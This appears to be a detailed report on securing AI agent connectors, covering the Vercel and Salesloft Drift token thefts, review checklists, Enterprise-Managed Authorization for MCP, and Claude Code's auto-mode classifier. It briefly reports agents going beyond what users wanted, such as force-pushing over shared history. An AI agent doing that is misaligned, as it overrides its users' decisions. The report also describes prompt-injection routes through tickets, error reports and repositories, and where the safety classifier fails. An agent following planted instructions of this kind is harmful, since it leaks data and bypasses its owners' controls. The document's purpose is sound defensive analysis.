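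Administrators can see connections of this kind in Google's administrator console, which lists the apps that have accessed company data, along with the number of users and the scopes each app requests. A new app usually appears there within 24 to 48 hours. An administrator who read the list could have noticed an unfamiliar AI company with broad access, though an app with a single user is easy to overlook among hundreds of others.

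Trend Micro recommends treating every OAuth grant as a supplier relationship, with its own security review and periodic renewal. Few companies could do that for every calendar add-on, so it is more realistic to start with the apps that hold high-risk scopes. Trend Micro also suggests revoking any app that nobody has used for 90 days. This is easy to do and stricter than Google's six-month rule, but it would still miss an abandoned agent that keeps running in the background. The usual alternative is to have an administrator decide which agents may connect, instead of relying on each employee's consent.

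Agent products make the problem larger than older add-ons did. Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told The Hacker News that the attack needed no new AI technique, but that these products collect many broad grants in one place, usually at young companies with immature security programmes. Blasco's company sells tools for monitoring such grants, but Context.ai fits the description well. Vercel believes the compromise of Context.ai's Google connection may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

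### The theft from Salesloft's Drift

A larger theft in August 2025 had involved Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft offers for corporate websites. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025). Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that between 8 and 18 August the attacker used stolen tokens to export support cases, account records and user details from companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. At Vercel, by contrast, the attacker went on from one employee's Workspace account to the company's internal systems and its customers' keys. The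 connections also came about differently, because Drift's victims were Salesloft's customers and had at least had an occasion to review the product, though a review would not necessarily have revealed that Salesloft would lose the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but its notice did not tell them that the old tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025).

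## The security review, and when it must be repeated

Two documents from 2026 describe what a company should find out before it connects a product like Drift. OpenAI published a security guide in August, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies abroad issued joint guidance, which CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced on 1 May.

### What to establish before allowing an agent

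OpenAI ends its guide with a seven-item checklist, which calls for a company to list its agents, rank them by the harm they could do, set conditions for giving any of them more access, limit each to its task, test the safeguards, review again after meaningful changes, and prepare to intervene. The agencies give much of the same advice across several chapters.

| What to establish | OpenAI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
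|---|---|---|
| Owner | An accountable owner for every deployment, including pilots | Legal accountability and risk ownership, set out in policy |
| Purpose | The business purpose of each deployment | A clear, constrained objective, with explicit rules on what the agent must not do |
| Systems reached | All systems and data within the agent's reach | No broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems |
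| Actions possible | Every action the agent can take, and which ones it can complete without another decision | A rating of each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| Credentials | Short-lived and specific to the task, never shared | A separate identity for each agent, and credentials that expire when the job ends |
| Means of stopping it | A way to stop the work and a way to revoke the access | A tested response plan, live interruption and a way back to an earlier, known-good version |

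The last row takes more work than it may seem to. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Shutting down Context.ai's product, for instance, did not cancel the stolen tokens. OpenAI wants each company to write down who responds to an incident and what must happen before the agent resumes. The company should also rehearse a compromised connector and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before granting broad autonomy.

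Reviewers should check credentials closely, because people in a hurry take shortcuts there. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the common ones. Employees share their own passwords with agents, and developers give a prototype a fixed API key because that is often the fastest way to get it running. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

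The answers also depend on who runs the agent. If a provider runs it, the provider has much of the responsibility for securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it may see and when it needs approval. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about the controls it operates, and to ask outside services for their threat models and past security audits.

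A company also has to test the safeguards. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The safeguards pass if the repository's own rules block the change even when the agent follows those instructions. This standard is sensible because the rules do not depend on the agent's behaviour, which tests reveal little about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations, and that agents may behave differently during testing.

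The two documents disagree about which tasks are suitable for agents. The agencies advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out OpenAI's agent that summarises customer cases, and probably most connections to customer records. OpenAI would have companies start with a narrow purpose and allow more once they have evidence that the limits work. Neither position is surprising, since OpenAI sells agents and the agencies lose nothing if a company decides not to use one. The agencies also explain how to arrange human approval for high-stakes actions, which suggests that they don't expect everyone to follow the stricter advice.

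### What should trigger another review

A new agent product needs its own review even if it uses only connectors the company already knows. For products already in use, OpenAI's listed reasons to repeat the review are new tools, new data access, more autonomy and a new execution environment, such as a move from the provider's servers to employees' laptops.

The clearest case for repeating the review is an update that gives a read-only connector a write action or a new destination for data. OpenAI wants the new function to stay blocked until the responsible owner has reviewed it. A company can't rely on consent screens to reveal the change. For example, Sentry's connector already holds write scopes, so Sentry could add another write tool without requesting new permissions. Someone therefore has to compare the list of tools before and after the update. The tool descriptions matter too, since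 agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

New data is harder to notice. If the personnel department moves its files into a shared folder that an agent can already search, the connector, its scopes and its actions stay the same, so the security team may not hear about the move. A company could ask the owners of sensitive data to check which agents can reach a folder before moving anything into it.

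An agent gains autonomy when an administrator lets it send replies without approval, or when it starts to run on a schedule with nobody watching. Its permissions are unchanged, but it can do more before a person has to make a decision.

A new combination of approved tools, like the one behind Tenet's attack through Sentry, also needs a review. OpenAI's two examples are access to sensitive data plus a way to send it outside, and a command line plus an unrestricted network connection.

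OpenAI's checklist does not list a new model version among its triggers for another review. This omission matters because a different model behind the same product could respond differently to the same planted text. The agencies do advise developers to evaluate agents under changed conditions, including a change of model. They also want organisations to keep assessing agents against evolving threats, which covers cases where the product hasn't changed. For example, a company that had approved Sentry's connector in May 2026 would have had good reason to review it again in June, when Tenet published its findings.

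### Three agent products and eight business systems

Suppose a furniture retailer uses three AI products (an office assistant, a coding agent and a customer service agent) and has eight business systems: a document store, email, chat, a ticket tracker, an error tracker, a code repository, customer records and accounts. If the security team reviews every product with every system, it does 3 × 8 = 24 reviews. If it reviews the connector to each system once and enters the result in a shared registry, it does eight connector reviews and three product reviews, or 11 in total.

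Both documents recommend some kind of registry. OpenAI's would record each connector's owner, its expected effect and the deployments allowed to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend one list of trusted outside components and another of approved tools and versions.

The figure of 24 is a maximum, because a coding agent has no business in the accounts. Say the retailer follows least privilege and grants only these connections:

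- office assistant: document store, email, chat, tickets and customer records
- coding agent: code repository, error tracker and tickets
- customer service agent: tickets, customer records, email and accounts

That leaves 12 pairings, only one more than the registry's 11 reviews. Each pairing review has to cover both a product and a connector, so the difference in work is larger than the difference in count. But the registry saves more work later, when something changes.

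| What happens | Reviews if each pairing is separate | Reviews with a shared registry |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer assesses all 12 connections for the first time | 12 | 11 |
| The ticket connector gains a write action | 3 | 1, plus a short check of each of the three products |
| The customer service agent may now send replies without approval | 4 | 1 |
| A fourth product arrives and uses five of the existing connectors | 5 | 1 |

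These savings depend on all the products using the same connector for a given system, which they may not do. For example, Sentry's own connector and Redpanda's both reach Sentry, but with different scopes and limits, so reviewers would learn little about one from assessing the other. If each of the retailer's products came with its own connectors, the registry would need 12 connector reviews and three product reviews, for a total of 15, whereas assessing the pairings separately would take 12.

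The team can reuse answers about the connector itself across products, such as who publishes it, what actions it offers, where it can send data, how it stores tokens and how to switch it off. The team has to review each agent's use of the connector separately, because the ticket connector may be harmless in the coding agent, which reads bug reports from colleagues, but risky in the customer service agent, which reads messages from strangers. This review covers each product's purpose and owner, whose access it uses, where it runs, which actions it takes without approval and which other connectors it has.

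Checking every combination of connectors could become too much work. Eight connectors form 28 pairs, and larger groups can matter too. A simpler method is to record in the registry which of three properties each connector has: it exposes sensitive data, it lets outsiders put text into what the agent reads, or it lets the agent send data out or run commands. An agent needs a closer review if its connectors together have all three.

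The retailer's customer service agent has all three, because it reads sensitive customer records, reads tickets written by strangers, and can send email outside the company. Each connector could pass its own review, but together they would let an attacker plant an instruction in a ticket that makes the agent email one customer's records to somebody else. Removing any connector would make the agent much less useful, but the retailer could restrict the email connector to replies to the customer whose ticket is open.

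A registry also misses agents that nobody has registered. The agencies want systems to refuse any agent or key that is not on the company's list. However, according to the NIST post, agents that run on employees' own computers, under the employees' accounts, are hard to bring into a central registry. Such an agent may look just like the employee to other systems.

### How strict to be

The main argument for strict re-review is that a connector can change after a company approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker alters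 contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

The company granted the excessive access on the first day, so the first review should have caught it, although a later review might have caught it too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises one of a customer support agent's components, and the agent keeps using permission decisions that its system stored at start-up. More frequent human reviews would be too slow to help. The agencies' remedy is for a central service to check identity and permission at every request.

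The breaches at Vercel and Salesloft also offer little direct support for strict re-review, because no account traces either breach to a connector that had gained new powers. Still, a company that never reviews a connector again depends entirely on the vendor to announce changes, and vendors may describe a new write action as a helpful feature.

The argument against strict controls is that people bypass slow ones. OpenAI says that controls which make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or push users towards "less governed alternatives". It offers no data for this and benefits when companies approve agents quickly, but the claim is plausible because employees can sometimes connect an agent that nobody has reviewed. This happened at Vercel, though nobody has suggested that a slow review was the reason.

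Neither OpenAI nor the agencies say how long a review takes, even anecdotally, so their documents can't show when a delay starts to cause more risk than it prevents. A company could collect its own figures by recording the days between each request and decision, and counting the unapproved agents that appear in its administrator console over the same period. If the number of unapproved agents rose whenever reviews took longer, the company would have some reason to speed up its reviews.

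Much of the conflict disappears if the company blocks only the new function during a re-review. When the retailer's ticket connector gains the ability to delete tickets, employees can keep searching tickets while the owner reviews the delete function. ChatGPT's setting for new write actions works this way. Blocking new functions would not help if an update changed an existing one, for example by sending every search to another company. The retailer would then have to suspend searching or accept the risk until someone had reviewed the change.

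The agencies' list of approved versions would help with such updates mainly when a company runs the software itself. Customers of Sentry's hosted connector get a new version when Sentry installs it. They can block individual tools if their agent product or gateway allows it, but they can't stay on an older version of the connector.

OpenAI asks for a new review after "meaningful" changes and leaves companies to decide which changes count. A workable rule would require one for any new write action, new destination, more sensitive data or removal of an approval step, but not for a corrected error message. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to permanent increases in access. If the retailer gives its office assistant access to the accounts only for the two weeks of an annual audit, the access ends automatically, and nobody has to remember to review it.

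### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

Reviews would be easier if every product identified its agents the same way, so that a company could tell an agent from the employee it works for. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working towards this. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NCCoE asked the public basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys.

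The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the February paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet produced a draft project description.

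Other parts of NIST's work are further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which are directly relevant to thefts like the one at Context.ai. In October, the agent identity team followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, with proposed use cases that include single agents and groups of agents.

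Companies can ask vendors for better credentials without waiting for all of this. The August NIST post argues that existing standards, including OAuth, can already be used to issue narrowly scoped tokens that work only for their intended service. A reviewer can therefore reject a connector that relies on one permanent key. The post is less certain about how often an agent should stop and ask a person for approval, and acknowledges that there may be no standard for that.

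## One administrator's decision in place of many consents

Once a company has reviewed a connector, someone still has to link it to each employee's account. In Claude, an administrator used to enable the connector for the organisation, and then every employee who wanted it had to sign in and consent separately. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an extension to MCP, removes the second step. An administrator approves the connection once, and the company's identity provider applies that decision to each employee.

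EMA builds on Cross App Access, a protocol that the identity company Okta introduced in June 2025. According to Okta (2026), the working group that maintains OAuth adopted it that September, and MCP incorporated it in November. Anthropic brought it to Claude on 18 June 2026.

Model Context Protocol's launch announcement lists three problems with asking each employee for consent. New staff have to connect each service separately, the security team cannot enforce a consistent policy, and people can link a personal account to a work tool. The identity provider may also have no record of a connection. If an employee signs in to the project tracker Asana through Okta but then links Claude to Asana on Asana's own consent screen, Okta does not record the link.

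### From sign-in to first call

Suppose an employee asks Claude which of their Asana tasks are overdue, and the company uses Okta. The exchange follows a specification by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, and runs like this:

1. The employee signs in to Claude through Okta. Okta gives Claude a signed statement of who the employee is, and a refresh token for later.
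2. Claude sends that statement back to Okta and asks for access to Asana on the employee's behalf, naming the scopes it wants.
3. Okta checks the company's policy, which can depend on the employee's groups and role. It can refuse, grant fewer scopes, or require a stronger sign-in first.
4. If the policy allows the access, Okta signs a second statement, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), and returns it to Claude.
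5. Claude presents the ID-JAG to Asana's authorisation server. The server checks it, finds the matching Asana account and issues an access token.
6. Claude calls Asana's connector with the access token and gets the list of tasks.

The employee takes part only in step 1. In the ordinary OAuth flow, they would also have gone to Asana's consent screen.

Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the ID-JAG as a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". It lists the identity provider that signed it, the employee, the agent's software, the authorisation server it is for and its expiry time. Asana's authorisation server must reject an ID-JAG that was issued for another company's server or is presented by software other than the one it lists. An agent cannot open anything in Asana with the ID-JAG alone, because only Asana's authorisation server can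 exchange it for an access token.

| Party | What it learns | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | That Asana is available in Claude | Whether to use it |
| Claude | Who the employee is and which scopes it has received | When to request access, and to what |
| Okta | That Claude requested access to Asana for this employee | Whether company policy allows it, and with which scopes |
| Asana's authorisation server | That the company's identity provider vouches for the employee and the request | Whether to accept, whether to narrow the scopes further, and how long the access token lasts |
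| Asana's connector | Which calls Claude makes | Whether the token is valid and covers each call |

Okta and Asana can therefore each restrict Claude's access. If Okta allows reading and writing but Asana's own rules allow only reading, Claude gets read access. But Okta does not see the calls in step 6. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* gives the example of an identity provider that records a token for reading chat messages at 14:02 but cannot detect that the agent has copied every channel by 14:03.

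### 14,000 consents or seven decisions

Seven connectors supported EMA when Anthropic launched it. If a company's 2,000 employees each connect all seven without EMA, they go through 2,000 × 7 = 14,000 consent screens. EMA replaces those screens with seven decisions by an administrator. The administrator would have to enable the seven connectors without EMA too, so the net saving is all 14,000 screens.

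That is the maximum for one round of consents. Most employees don't need every tool, and if the average employee used three of the seven, the total would be 6,000. The total also grows over time. Another 200 employees could add as many as 1,400 consents, and an eighth connector could add 2,000 for the existing staff. With EMA, the new employees require no new decision if they join groups that already have access, and the eighth connector requires one decision.

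If a consent takes half a minute, eliminating 14,000 of them saves about 117 hours, but only three and a half minutes per employee. The bigger benefit is probably that nobody has to find the right connector, choose the right account and understand a list of scopes before starting work. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes an IT engineer at the finance company Ramp, which has 2,000 employees on the system. The engineer describes new employees who used to face a queue of approvals and now start with everything connected. The quote comes from launch publicity and does not include how many consents Ramp's staff had been completing.

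Approving seven connectors for a whole company also takes more than seven clicks. According to Slack, a company needs an owner of its Slack organisation, a "SuperAdmin" in Okta and an owner in Claude to set up the Slack connector. If all seven connectors needed work in three places, there would be 21 pieces of configuration, possibly split among several people who rarely talk to one another. That would still be far less work than individual consents in a company of 2,000, but it might not save any in a company of ten, which has at most 70 consents to replace.

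### What administrators can control

According to Anthropic's current help page, an administrator chooses which roles automatically receive each Claude connector and which permissions Claude may request. The administrator can then narrow those permissions for a particular role. For example, designers and engineers could both get Asana, but only the engineers' agents would be allowed to create tasks.

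A company can also start with one team. The administrator gives that team a custom role, selects only that role for the connector, and adds everyone else later. This is a sensible way to check whether the sign-in works and whether the scopes are too broad.

Some of the benefit comes from replacing bad workarounds. The database company Supabase used to let only an organisation's owner authorise its Claude connector. Supabase's security chief says in Anthropic's announcement that the alternative was to give everyone on the team personal access tokens. *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (Kilic and gregnr, 2026) explains that under EMA, each person's agent works with the role that person already has in Supabase. A developer with read-only access gets a read-only agent, and nobody has to become an owner to use the connector.

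Administrators can require a connector to work only through the identity provider, which stops employees from linking a personal account by accident. Or they can leave ordinary browser sign-in on as a fallback. Claude then tries the identity provider first and asks the employee to sign in individually if that fails, so a fault at the provider doesn't lock people out. But the fallback brings back the consent screen and the choice of account. A company that adopted EMA mainly to keep personal accounts out should switch it off and accept an occasional outage.

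### When someone leaves the company

Without EMA, an administrator cutting off a departing employee's agent might have to revoke a separate grant in each tool. With EMA, the administrator deactivates the employee in Okta, which then stops issuing ID-JAGs for them.

This revocation takes effect immediately for new requests, but an existing access token can remain valid afterward. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the revocation as immediate. Anthropic's help page is more accurate, stating that existing sessions end when the connector's token expires or someone revokes it.

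The delay can exceed 24 hours. In the examples given by Parecki and colleagues, an ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token it produces lasts 24 hours. If Okta issues an ID-JAG just before an administrator deactivates the employee, Claude could exchange it five minutes later for a token that works for another 24 hours. With a one-hour token, the longest delay would be an hour and five minutes.

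Short token lifetimes don't inconvenience employees, because Claude uses its refresh token from Okta to get a new ID-JAG in the background. Okta can apply the current policy at each renewal, so access reflects changes of role as well as departures.

Anthropic's launch post suggests that the customer's administrators can shorten these lifetimes. But *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that the tool's authorisation server sets the access token's lifetime. A customer may therefore depend on Asana or Figma to choose a short one, and should ask about it during the product review.

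The connection still has no fixed end date. It lasts as long as the refresh token from Okta, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as long-lived for now. This token would apparently be less useful to a thief than the one stolen from Context.ai's user at Vercel, because Okta accepts it only from software that can also prove it is Claude. Access tokens have no such protection by default, but Parecki and colleagues describe an optional way to tie one to a key that only the agent's software holds.

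Kurktchiev notes in *The Complicating Factors of Deploying MCP in the Enterprise* that there is no standard way to cancel an ID-JAG if an agent starts to misbehave, and that one ID-JAG can produce several access tokens. Kurktchiev works for Teleport, which sells a different method of controlling agents' access and paid for the research behind these criticisms, Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026). The criticisms are still fair, since Parecki and colleagues explicitly allow software to reuse an ID-JAG while it is valid. An ID-JAG's short life limits the problem, but the access tokens matter more, and a company needs to know how to revoke them at each tool.

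### When the administrator makes a mistake

With central control, a mistake can affect many more accounts. An employee who grants too many permissions exposes one account, but if an administrator selects every built-in role instead of the intended pilot team, 2,000 agents gain access at once, and nobody sees a consent screen that might have prompted a question.

Broad settings are also easy to choose. Okta's guide for the beta told administrators to set the scope condition for each connector to "Allow all". That may have been reasonable for a test with selected customers, but an administrator who kept it afterwards would be relying on Claude's settings and the tool itself to limit the scopes. Turning on EMA can also replace an existing control. According to Atlassian's *Configure enterprise-managed authentication*, the identity provider's policies then determine who can connect, instead of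 Atlassian's own list of permitted domains.

An administrator's mistaken setting would affect far more agents than one employee's mistaken consent. Each agent could still act only on what its user can already reach, but text planted in a widely shared document could mislead many of them.

Individual consent makes a company depend on its least careful employee. If one person in a thousand would approve a dangerous grant, a company of 2,000 should expect about two such grants, and one was enough at Vercel. A few administrators making seven decisions can spend more time on each than 2,000 employees making 14,000 will, and they can correct a mistake in one place. On balance, central approval seems safer, provided a second person checks the settings and the company starts with a pilot.

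Rebholz, in *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*, welcomed the feature in June but warned of a "false sense of security". EMA controlled who received a connector, but Rebholz thought it did too little to control what they could do with it. Slack's connector, for example, had tools for reading messages and for sending them in the user's name, and Rebholz wanted different permissions for different people. Rebholz's company sells such controls. The role-specific scopes on Anthropic's current help page address only part of this criticism, because one scope can cover several tools, as Sentry's `event:read` did. A company still has to restrict individual tools in Claude or in a gateway.

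### Access that employees never saw

An employee who never sees a consent screen may not know what their agent can reach. They could open Claude on their first day and find it already connected to Slack, Asana and the company's design files. Normally, when Claude needs access to a tool, it shows a card with a button to connect. With EMA, it can get the token and retry the call without showing the employee anything.

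Losing the consent page affects vendors too. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) points out that employees often used that page to choose the account, the workspace and the scopes. The vendor's software now has to work these out from the ID-JAG. WorkOS warns that if the software matches an employee to the wrong record, that person can end up with two identities in the tool.

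Kurktchiev's stronger version of the complaint is that an agent can request any scope the company's policy allows, even one irrelevant to the current task. If the policy lets the employee's agent delete Asana tasks, nothing in EMA prevents it from requesting that permission when the employee has only asked for a list of them. An ordinary consent screen would not reliably prevent this either, because employees don't see it again for a scope they have already granted.

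The main reply is that consent screens protected companies less than they appeared to. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. It offers no measurements, but the Vercel employee did grant "Allow All". The company also owns the data in most cases, so it has a better claim than the employee to decide which products may read it.

That reply justifies moving the decision to an administrator, but it doesn't justify failing to tell employees what the agent can access. Someone who knows that Claude can search their Slack messages can more easily notice when an answer draws on a channel it shouldn't. A company could give new employees a short list of what their agent can read and change, without asking them to approve it. EMA also doesn't change approvals for individual actions. An administrator can connect Slack for everyone and still have Claude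 ask before it sends a message.

### Connections that bypass the identity provider

EMA covers only the connectors that an administrator has set up to use it. SlashID describes a developer who installs a connector on their own computer and gives it a personal access token. The connector never contacts an authorisation server, so the identity provider has no record of it, and deactivating the developer's Okta account may not affect the token. EMA also does not cover connectors that require no authentication, because Claude has no reason to present an ID-JAG.

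Even within Claude, members can add personal connectors on top of the managed ones, according to Anthropic's help page. EMA also would not have blocked the Vercel employee's grant, which only Google Workspace's settings could have stopped.

Supporters could reply that people will make fewer unofficial connections if the official ones work from the first day. Supabase is a plausible example, because its customers no longer have to give out personal tokens to let developers use Claude. MCP's announcement attributes "brittle workarounds" to repeated consent, but it includes no figures on how common they were or how many disappeared. A company that wants to reduce unofficial connections still has to block them in Google Workspace and its other systems, and search for tokens on employees' computers. EMA makes these measures easier to defend, because employees have a convenient alternative.

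### What a small vendor has to build

Before customers can manage a connector this way, the company that makes it must set up its authorisation server to accept ID-JAGs and advertise that it does. The server needs a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer, so that it rejects ID-JAGs issued by one customer's Okta account for another customer's employees. The company must also register Claude in advance, because EMA does not work with software that registers itself on first contact.

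WorkOS expects vendors to maintain both this route and the ordinary consent screen for some time, with a set of tests for each. A small vendor might also lose a way of finding customers. Previously, once an administrator had enabled a connector, each employee could choose to try it. WorkOS argues that adoption now depends on an administrator working in a console the vendor never sees.

Vendors that rent their sign-in service have less technical work to do. Auth0, which Okta owns, says support takes a single switch on an existing connection, plus some configuration. WorkOS also sells a service that handles ID-JAGs, so both companies benefit if the work sounds necessary but easy. Exa, a search company, and Context7, which supplies software documentation to coding agents, both offer EMA, which is some independent evidence that smaller vendors can manage it.

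Vendors can sell without supporting EMA, because ordinary OAuth still works for customers who permit it. The pressure to support it would come from large customers who make it a condition of purchase. Slack offers EMA only on its Enterprise+ plan and Context7 only to enterprise teams, so a small customer may have to pay extra for the safer arrangement.

### Who supports it now

The first seven connectors were for Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, and the first customers included HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow. Anthropic made the feature generally available on 24 August, according to WorkOS, and added Datadog, Notion and Slack. Anthropic's current help page lists these ten. Google Drive and Sentry are not among them, so a company whose agents mainly read documents and error reports would gain little so far.

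Anthropic's support covers Claude's chat, Claude Code and Cowork. Microsoft shipped a preview in its code editor, VS Code, on 3 June, two weeks before Anthropic's launch. WorkOS reports that Microsoft described the ID-JAG in its release notes as an emerging standard without wide adoption. MCP's announcement names no other agent products, and Context7's version works only with Claude Code. A company that uses several agent products may therefore manage access centrally for one of them while its employees still go through consent screens for the rest.

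The choice of identity provider is even narrower, as Anthropic's help page lists only Okta, with more to come. Any provider can adopt the standard, but it works only if the identity provider, the agent product and the tool all support it. The May 2026 version of the ID-JAG specification was still a working draft, so details could change even though MCP lists its own extension as stable.

Atlassian's current instructions include a second option that needs no Okta account. An administrator can select "Claude-issued" as the identity source, and Claude then issues the authorisation that Atlassian accepts. More companies can use this option, but it removes an independent check, because Okta, a separate company, no longer confirms that policy allows Claude to reach Atlassian on the employee's behalf. Anthropic's systems both request and authorise the access, so Atlassian's own rules are the only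 outside check left.

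## Approving each action: what was measured in Claude Code

Asking employees to approve an agent's actions protects a company only if they read the requests. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how well people do this in Claude Code, its coding agent.

Coding agents ask for approval often. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, used to pause for approval three times while fixing one failing test: before running the tests, before editing the source file and before running the tests again. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) acknowledge that each prompt made sense on its own but that the friction added up on longer tasks. Claude Code's Manual mode works similarly, asking before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, and a single one can do anything from listing a folder to deleting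 a database.

### Ways to avoid the prompts

Developers who tire of approving each step have several alternatives.

| Arrangement | What decides on each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The developer, at every prompt | Constant interruptions, which people stop reading |
| Standing allow-rule | A rule the developer set earlier | A broad rule also covers commands the developer never considered |
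| Sandbox | The operating system, which limits what a command can reach | Each new capability needs configuring |
| Skipping checks | Nothing, apart from a few built-in exceptions | No protection against mistakes or planted instructions |
| Auto mode | A second model, called the classifier | The classifier sometimes judges wrongly |

An allow-rule for `npm test` lets the agent run a project's tests and little else, while a rule for any command that starts with `python` lets it run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

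According to the same post, 62% of users had either skipped the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions in a one-week sample started with every tool trusted. If a company relies on approval prompts, its developers may already have switched many of them off.

A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command without requiring anyone's approval, and developers can combine it with auto mode. But Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands. It would not stop an agent from changing a customer record through a connector, because that change happens on another company's server.

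### How the classifier decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team customers and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. In auto mode, each action goes through roughly these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the developer or the company has set. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the developer, and a narrow allow-rule lets the action through. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python.
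2. Claude Code allows most file reading, and edits inside the project folder. It makes exceptions for some sensitive files, including the agent's own configuration.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and many connector calls, go to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to cause a bad decision. It also does not read files, web pages or tool results, which could contain planted instructions. A separate check screens that material and warns Claude if any of it looks like prompt injection.

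Auto mode should stop the simplest form of Tenet's attack with fake Sentry reports, even if the planted report has fooled the agent. The classifier would receive only the developer's request for help with open errors and the agent's attempt to download and run unfamiliar code, which is on the default block list.

Without tool results, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, a developer might type "cancel my job" and the agent might then try to cancel a job with a particular number. The classifier receives the same command whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

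Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions that the first has flagged. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The two stages together would have blocked 0.4%.

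The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, each one changes the rate by almost two percentage points.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had not found a fix that was worth its side effects.

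### When control returns to the developer

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. If the developer approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, in an unattended run Claude skips the blocked action and continues with other work.

Developers can overrule many blocks, but they have to be specific. To allow a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, a developer has to tell Claude which branch it can force-push to. The classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, so a developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

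A developer can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling Claude not to deploy anything before a review. The classifier enforces this limit even when its usual rules would allow the deployment. It finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops old messages to save space in a long session. A deny rule is safer for actions that must never happen.

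Amazon launched Kiro's version in November and leaves it off by default. Besides allowing or blocking an action, its reviewer can refer uncertain cases to the user. In a one-week internal sample, about 2% of the actions it reviewed went to the user and under 1% were blocked. That seems a better use of people's attention than prompting for every action, although Giri and Raina give no figures on how well users judged the uncertain cases.

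### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post. The figure in the March post was 93%, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. Kiro's users approved 97.1%, so high approval rates occur in more than one product.

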